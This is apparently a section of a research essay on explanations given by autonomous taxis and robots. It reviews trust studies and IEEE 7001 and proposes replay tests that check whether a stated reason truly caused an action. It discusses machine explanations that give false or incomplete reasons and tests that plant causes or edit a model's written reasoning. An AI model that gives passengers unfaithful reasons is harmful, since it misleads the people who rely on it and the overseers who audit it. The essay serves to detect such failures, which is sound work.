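Trust also depends on when the explanation comes. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) reports a simulator experiment in which 32 people took four rides. On one ride, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it explained within a second after acting, and on the fourth, it asked for permission first. People rated their trust highest when the explanation came beforehand. When the researchers averaged the before and after rides, trust was no higher than on the ride without explanations. Anxiety didn't differ significantly among the four rides.

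The early explanations were no more accurate than the late ones, so the extra trust must have come from something else. The most likely reason is that passengers had time to prepare, but the rides also had different events, which may explain part of the difference.

At 40 km/h, a taxi travels 78 metres in seven seconds, but it would reach an object that appears 15 metres ahead in less than a second and a half. Passengers most want explanations for sudden stops, but will therefore usually get them afterwards, when they do least for trust. An early explanation describes a plan that the car may still change.

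### Explanations with nothing in them

Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but adds no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared such explanations with useful ones in a program that taught chess tactics. After recommending a move, the program told some learners "This move is the most advantageous", which they could already infer from the recommendation. It told others "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Both groups were about equally satisfied, but those given useful explanations did better on later puzzles.

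The same researchers repeated the comparison with 189 people who were learning when to claim an American state pension (*Beyond Satisfaction*, 2025). In a test without help, people who had practised with useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had practised with empty ones. People given empty explanations did no better than those given none. Participants again found the useful and empty explanations equally satisfying.

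It is less clear whether empty explanations also raise trust. Shymanski and colleagues describe a small study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations from an app that recommended healthy food raised trust as much as real ones. In a study by Liu, empty explanations did so only when people thought a human had given them. If Liu's result holds in taxis, an empty explanation would raise trust more when it came from a human support agent than when it appeared on a screen.

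Unlike an empty reason, a false one contains information that can mislead. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this with forecasts of a household's electricity use, some of which were shown with an explanation that belonged to a different forecast. The mismatched explanations raised readers' confidence about as much as the correct ones, and neither kind made readers' judgements more accurate. The readers were language models standing in for people, so the result only hints at how passengers would respond. The same test could be run with passengers by giving some of them an explanation from another trip. If they rated it as highly as the explanation for their own trip, their ratings would reflect little more than the presence of an explanation.

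### Robots that refuse, apologise or contradict

Recent experiments with robots measure separately several effects that a single trust score would combine. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot gave an explanation. The experiment did not compare true explanations with false ones, so an invented excuse might have worked just as well.

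*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) studied people's reactions to robot mistakes on construction-style tasks. Expressive apologies made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable and capable. Participants who were pessimistic about robots cared more about seeing the error corrected. Questionnaires should ask separately whether people feel reassured and whether they believe the robot works, since the two evidently differ.

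In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered, for example about taking medication. When the robot revealed less about how it worked, people more often assumed that their own memory was wrong, but how much it revealed did not significantly affect their trust or decisions. A passenger who thinks a pedestrian was standing still might also doubt what she saw when the screen shows that the car is yielding to him. This is a guess, because none of these three experiments had a robot give a false reason for its own action.

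### Measuring prediction instead of trust

Passengers' trust is a poor guide to whether a company's explanations are accurate. Giving explanations earlier raised trust without making them more accurate, and faithfully reporting a detection error would probably lower it. Regular riders might judge accuracy better than people in a one-hour experiment, since they would eventually notice if a taxi kept giving "yielding to pedestrians" as its reason on empty streets. But if someone happened to be standing on the kerb, even regular riders could not tell that the taxi was acting for a different reason.

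User studies are more informative when they measure whether an explanation helps people predict what the machine will do. Suppose researchers simulate the taxi with the radar fault, so they know why it braked. Half the passengers read "Yielding to pedestrian" and half read "Braking for an object ahead". The researchers then ask everyone whether the taxi would have braked without the man, and whether it will brake for the next person standing on a kerb. The first group would probably be more satisfied and more often wrong. The CW-Net study included prediction questions like these. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) similarly measures how well people learn and remember a robot's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. It reports a trend towards better retention when the teaching includes mistakes for learners to explain.

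To test whether an explanation helps people understand a machine's decisions, the correct answers have to come from the machine itself. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, gave 83 people a quiz about videos of crashes and near-crashes. The median score was 65 for those who had read an explanation and 57 for those who had only watched. The researchers had told participants that the videos came from an autonomous vehicle, but they were recordings of human drivers. The explanations and the quiz also drew on the same expert notes, so some of the gain may have come from remembering the text. The experiment shows that people can learn about a scene from an explanation, but it could not test whether they understood a planner's decisions, because no planner was involved.

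An explanation that improves people's predictions of a system's behavior doesn't necessarily reflect the real causes of that behavior, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation shows. An explanation that correctly attributes a vehicle's action to a one-off radar fault may not help passengers predict what it will do on the next trip.

### When reassurance is enough

Many designers would object that passengers don't want to be told what caused the car's actions, but only want to know that it has detected what they have noticed, and otherwise to be left alone. The preference for human-sounding reasons that Ehsan and colleagues found fits this view, as does much of *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026). In that study, 41 people rode in a virtual-reality car under two policies. In one, a voice announced every event immediately. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited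 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing.

On a scale of 1 to 7, the selective voice reduced the feeling of interruption from 3.71 to 2.14, while trust was practically identical (4.96 against 4.95). Usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71, and the drop occurred in the situations where the voice stayed silent. Passengers who had trusted autonomous vehicles least beforehand were the least happy with the silence.

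The objection is right when the event is harmless and the passenger has no decision to make. Shymanski and colleagues give the example of a car that takes the same detour around roadworks every day and need not keep explaining it. The objection is wrong when the passenger will act on the explanation, for instance by getting out, reporting a fault or later stepping in front of another car of the same kind.

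A brief message can imply more than its designers intend. One participant in *When2Talk* wanted to hear about an emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". But Hamid and colleagues had recorded the messages in advance, and a script played them at set moments. In a real taxi, "Pedestrian ahead" should appear only if the software has detected a pedestrian. If it appears just as the car brakes, most passengers will assume the car is braking for the pedestrian, even though the message gives no reason. A message such as "Stopping briefly, please stay seated" avoids that problem.

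## How to test a deployed vehicle's or robot's explanations

A passenger who reads "Yielding to pedestrian" and can see a pedestrian has no reason to doubt the message, even if the taxi braked because of a radar reflection. Finding the error requires a record of the data the software was using at that moment and a way to rerun the software with one thing changed. Researchers have done this with single models, but no published study appears to cover a whole product, where a planner chooses the movement, another program picks the message on the screen, and a support agent answers passengers' calls.

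A test of the whole product could join the published methods together and add some steps that are still only proposals.

| Step | Published so far | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the sensor data, decision variables, remote commands and exact words | A draft recorder standard for robots; for taxis, a proposal | The company; passengers can save the words |
| Replay the event unchanged | Done with open driving models | The company; researchers with open weights |
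| Replay it without the cited cause | Done with open driving models | The company; researchers with open weights; a regulator, through the company |
| Replay it without an uncited object | Proposal | The same |
| Remove two causes together | The logic is published; for deployed vehicles, a proposal | The same |
| Plant a known cause | Done with a home robot and with language models; for screens and support staff, a proposal | The company; passengers, in a small way |
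| Edit the written reasoning and compare with a paraphrase | Done with open driving models | The company; researchers with open weights |

### Saving what the machine knew and what people were told

Testers can't find a cause in the later steps if the record leaves it out, so a taxi should store its raw sensor data, the objects it detected, the trajectories its planner considered and what ruled them out, and every command from remote staff. Engineers also need the software version and random seeds to rerun the event. The record must include the exact words the user received from each channel and when they appeared, because a note such as "informed rider of delay" leaves out the explanation being tested.

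The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that the recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state.

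In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that deal directly with people. A record can include the user's command, the robot's reply, and a code for the robot's decision with a reason in words. In their example, a wheeled robot turns left, and the record lists decision code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". The record also contains eight infrared readings, two of them higher than the rest, so an investigator can at least see that the robot had sensed something.

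This draft comes closer than any of the rules for taxis to storing an explanation next to the decision it explains, but all these fields are optional. The draft also suggests recording motor and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and a camera picture every 10, which would be far too slow for a car. Uber's car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. In that time, a recorder with those settings would have stored two or three sets of readings and perhaps no picture. When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest records, so an operator would have to copy them soon after a complaint. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the project had by then built and tested model recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MiRo.

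*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says such a recorder would let investigators discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible for the robots the paper discusses, whose ethical reasoning passes through explicit states that a recorder can copy. A neural network has no such readable sequence of states. If one controls the robot, the recorded line "obstacle detected" is more text from the robot's software and could be as wrong as a message on a screen. To test whether the obstacle caused the action, someone still has to remove it and run the robot again.

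Winfield, van Maris and colleagues also suggest that the recorder could help a robot answer users who ask "Why did you just do that?" They admit that this breaks their own rule that data should flow into the recorder and never back to the robot. It would also spoil any test that compares the robot's answers with the log, because an answer taken from the logged reason will always match the log, whatever the real cause was.

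### What the IEEE 7001 standard checks

The engineering association IEEE lists its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, as active (IEEE, 2022). The standard applies to driverless vehicles, care robots, and software such as medical advisers, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022).

In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft standard they helped to write. It defines transparency as passing on information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and meaningful to the person receiving it. This is close to requiring faithful explanations. The draft sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups of people, including users and accident investigators.

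| Level | For users of a robot | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log also holds the main decisions, in a standard format |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The log also holds the reasons for those decisions |
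| 5 | Not defined | Tools for viewing the log |

An assessor checks whether each feature is present, so a robot that answered every "why" question with "I saw a person" would have the feature required for level 3. The assessor could object that the answers aren't honest, but the drafters describe no procedure for checking. Replaying events could be one way to check. A robot with nothing but a suitable user manual would also comply. The drafters say it would be misleading to call such a system "compliant" without giving its levels.

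The "what would you do if" function might be the easiest to test. If a robot answers that it would have kept driving had the pedestrian not been there, an engineer can remove the pedestrian in a simulator and check whether the robot keeps driving.

### Taking away the stated cause

The tester first replays the recorded event unchanged and checks that the car stops again. She then removes whatever the explanation cited. In software built from separate modules, she can delete the object from the planner's list. If the planner also receives unlabelled numbers from the perception network, as Waymo's does, those numbers may still contain information about the object, so she has to remove it from the sensor data instead.

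Erasing objects from camera footage is laborious. Manalu and colleagues had to outline each object in every frame from every camera that showed it, which took 1,332 outlines for the 157 objects they erased for Alpamayo 1.5. Even the best-rated of the three erasing methods they compared could leave traces, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. The models they tested drive from cameras. For a taxi that also has radar and lidar, the tester would have to remove the object from all three kinds of data, or the car might still brake for a pedestrian who was erased from the video but remains in the lidar data.

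Manalu and colleagues did not remove objects that weren't cited in the model's explanations. Without that control, nobody can tell whether a car changed its plan because the pedestrian was gone or because the image had been edited. The uncited object should be about as large and as close to the car's path as the cited one, because erasing a distant litter bin alters the image much less than erasing a lorry.

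### An invented example with 400 stops

Suppose a taxi company's screens named an object as the reason for several thousand stops last month, and a tester draws 400 of them at random. In 200 she removes the named object, and 120 of the stops vanish, meaning that the planner no longer plans to stop. In the other 200 she removes a comparable object that the screen did not name, and 20 vanish. The difference is

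120/200 − 20/200 = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50

The difference of 0.50 between the two proportions has a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200), or about 0.041. Its 95% interval is 0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.041, or about 0.42 to 0.58.

The named objects clearly mattered more often than the unnamed ones. If the screen had been naming objects at random, the two groups would have mattered about equally often. But the result doesn't mean that half the messages were faithful, and it can't show whether the message any particular passenger read was true.

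The 20 stops in the control group may have vanished because the unnamed object was a real cause that the message left out, or because the editing disrupted the planner. If editing explains all 20, it could also explain 20 of the 120, and the named object would have mattered in only half the stops. If editing explains none of them, the named object mattered in 60% of the stops.

A message can also pass the test while leaving out part of the cause. Suppose a taxi stops behind a parked van because oncoming traffic prevents it from pulling out. If the van is removed, the taxi doesn't stop, so "Waiting for parked vehicle" passes. But the message omits the oncoming traffic, without which the taxi would also have driven on.

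The tester should report results separately for each message, for day and night, and for each kind of cause, because an average can hide the failures that matter most. A program that always named the nearest object ahead might do as well as this one in ordinary traffic and be wrong every time a sensor misfired. Separate results show whether explanations are about equally good across different groups of inputs, a property Subhash and colleagues call homogeneity.

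### When either cause would have been enough

In 80 of the first 200 stops, the car stopped even without the object named in its message. These messages are not necessarily all false. Suppose a taxi stops at a red light while a pedestrian is crossing, and the screen shows "Yielding to pedestrian". Either the light or the pedestrian is enough to stop the car, so removing one at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

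The tester has to remove both together as well. With two possible causes, three replays distinguish the cases:

| Removed | Either is enough | Both are needed | Only the named one matters | Only the other matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named cause | Stops | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |
| Other cause | Stops | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| Both | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

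The case with the red light and the pedestrian belongs in the first column of results, the parked van with oncoming traffic in the second, and the taxi that braked for a radar reflection while a man stood on the kerb in the last. The reasoning behind the first column comes from Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, which allows other facts to change during the test.

Suppose the tester now applies this to the 80 remaining stops. In 35, removing a different object alone prevents the stop, so the message gave a false reason. In 30, she has to remove both the named object and another one to prevent the stop, so the message gave a true reason but left out a second. In the last 15, nothing she removes makes a difference. The record is probably missing the cause, which might be an unlogged remote command. By this count, 150 of the 200 messages, or 75%, named something that mattered, before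 adjusting for the effects of editing.

The number of replays grows quickly. With 12 objects in the scene, pairing the named one with each of the others takes 11 more runs, and adding a third object to each pair takes another 55. A shortcut is to remove everything except the named object. If the car still stops, that object was enough by itself to make it stop. But this is a much larger edit, because it turns a busy street into an almost empty one.

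### Strange pictures and runs that don't repeat

A car company could object that its software has never encountered an edited street and might react to the editing itself. High ratings from people don't rule this out, because a network can respond to traces that people can't see. The uncited-object control partly addresses the objection. The tester could also erase the pedestrian and then paste him back with the same editing software. If the taxi no longer stops for the restored pedestrian, the editing caused the change and she should discard the event.

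The other way to avoid the problem is to physically change the scene instead of editing it. Kenny and colleagues removed a real traffic cone and drove their car past the same place again. A company could do the same with a dummy pedestrian on a test track, but only for a small number of scenes.

A replay can drift from the original run even when the text is unedited. When Nguyen and colleagues put Alpamayo 1.5's own text back unchanged, each individual plan matched the original, but small differences built up as the car drove on in the simulator. After 5.9 seconds the car was on average 0.6 metres behind the original run (interval: 1.2 metres behind to no difference). This gap hardly matters when testing whether a car stops, but it is larger than many of the nudges described in Alpamayo's explanations.

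A real taxi adds other sources of variation, such as data that reach the planner a few milliseconds late. The tester could replay each unedited event ten times and keep only the events in which the car stops in at least nine replays. She should publish how many she dropped, since the dropped events may include some caused by a timing fault.

If the car no longer stops in the test, it would be further down the road than it was in the recording, and the recorded images would no longer match its view. Testers can therefore use recorded data to check whether the planner still planned to stop, but testing what the car does next requires a simulator that can draw the street from its new position.

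### Planting a cause and asking about it

The tester can also create a cause for an action and check whether the explanation mentions it, as Love, Gebellí and colleagues did with their home-assistance robot and others did by putting hints in exam questions. The method suits testing a whole product because it works on people as well as on software.

On a test track, a remote assistant could tell a taxi to hold for 30 seconds while a dummy pedestrian stands on the kerb. A tester in the back seat photographs the screen, asks the voice assistant why the car has stopped, and calls support. The support agent should know that some calls are tests, but not that this one is. The tester then records whether each channel mentioned the remote instruction, gave another reason, or gave none. A refusal, like those Waymo's unreleased assistant was told to give, counts as giving no reason and should be scored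 as neither an unfaithful explanation nor a success.

This test also needs control rides, where a red light held the car for just as long. Suppose support agents mention the remote team on 18 of 20 test rides and 17 of 20 control rides. They would be giving their usual answer, whatever had held the car.

If an agent gets the cause wrong, the company needs to know whether the agent had the information. It could give two groups of agents the same case file, but delete the remote instruction from one group's copy. If both groups give the same explanation, the agents aren't using that entry, perhaps because it is hard to find on their screens, which would not be their fault.

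Engineers could plant the phantom object too, by adding a stationary object to the car's list of detections while the dummy stands on the kerb. They would then know what made the car brake. If the screen showed "Yielding to pedestrian", the company would know the explanation was false, and could change the message program and run the test again.

### Changing the written reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the tester also changes the meaning of that text and checks whether this affects the action more than a paraphrase does. In published tests of this kind, the effect of meaning has ranged from none to moderate, so a company can't assume the result for its own model.

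The test can't be run on some models. Manalu and colleagues left out Impromptu, which fills in a fixed planning template instead of writing about the scene, and AutoDrive-R2, which writes its coordinates as text and has no separate sentence stating a decision. Replays with objects removed still work for those models.

A passenger may see only a short message derived from the reasoning. The tester should therefore check whether editing the reasoning changes the message as well as the movement. If the tester edits the reasoning to cite a red light and the screen still shows "Yielding to pedestrian", the message is not based on that reasoning.

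### When measures of faithfulness disagree

A company's explanations could pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common measures with a small example. A model gives an input a score of 20, based on four features. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three competing explanations each assign a weight to every feature and "name" the two with the highest weights.

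| Features named | Error in predicting the effect of each removal (lower is better) | Score lost when only the named features remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the named features are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. The third explanation ranks highest when the tester removes the features it names, 3 and 4. Those features have the smallest individual effects, but the explanation still ranks highest because removing both together has a far larger effect than the sum of the two.

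Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the measures is a faulty version of another. A list of reasons can mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. The list doesn't show which, so testers have to choose the claim to test based on what the explanation is for. Subhash and colleagues found that what one paper calls robustness another may call fidelity, so a company that publishes a "fidelity score" should publish the formula with it.

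Their main case comes from American lending, where a bank that refuses credit must give its principal reasons. Suppose late payments add 3 to an applicant's risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, while a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4, but only when both are present. A method proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2. A letter with room for two reasons would then name late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. A taxi screen with room for one reason could mislead in the same way if it divided responsibility between causes that matter only together.

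"Yielding to pedestrian" most naturally means that the taxi would have driven on if the pedestrian hadn't been there, so the main test is to remove the pedestrian and see whether the taxi still yields. Someone who wants to know whether the next taxi will stop for her needs to know whether a pedestrian alone is enough to make it yield. To test that, the tester keeps the pedestrian and removes the other objects. The tester should write down which claim she is testing before she starts, and report both results if they differ.

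She also has to decide what to put in the pedestrian's place. Shanklin and colleagues think a refused applicant should be compared with someone who only just qualified, not with an ideal customer. Similarly, for a taxi, she might move the man two metres back from the kerb instead of deleting him, which would test whether the car stopped because of where he stood. Their analysis covers explanations that list or weight a model's inputs, so the approach still needs to be tried on sentences on a screen.

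### Who could run the test

A passenger can photograph the screen, note the time, and ask support the same question she asked the assistant. She can also test an explanation against a cause she already knows by asking the car to pull over, then asking support why it stopped. She can't remove an object from the scene to see whether the car would act differently, and one ride proves little, but a consumer group could collect a few hundred such answers.

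Outside researchers can run the replays and the edits to reasoning if a developer has released the model's weights. Both Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues worked with downloaded models. Their results apply to those models but may not apply to the version in a commercial car. Researchers working this way also have no access to the screen program or the support desk.

A regulator with logs could start by comparing each message with the planner's record for the same second. This would expose a message that named an object the car never detected, or one that gave traffic as the reason while a remote assistant was holding the car. It would not expose "Yielding to pedestrian" in the taxi with the radar fault, because the log did include the man. The regulator would need to have the software rerun to catch that message, and few regulators could operate a company's driving system themselves.

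Only the company can run every step, and it has a stake in the result, so the regulator could choose the 400 stops and the objects to remove, and decide in advance what counts as a vanished stop. The company would then run the replays, and an outside engineer would repeat a few dozen of them on the company's machines.
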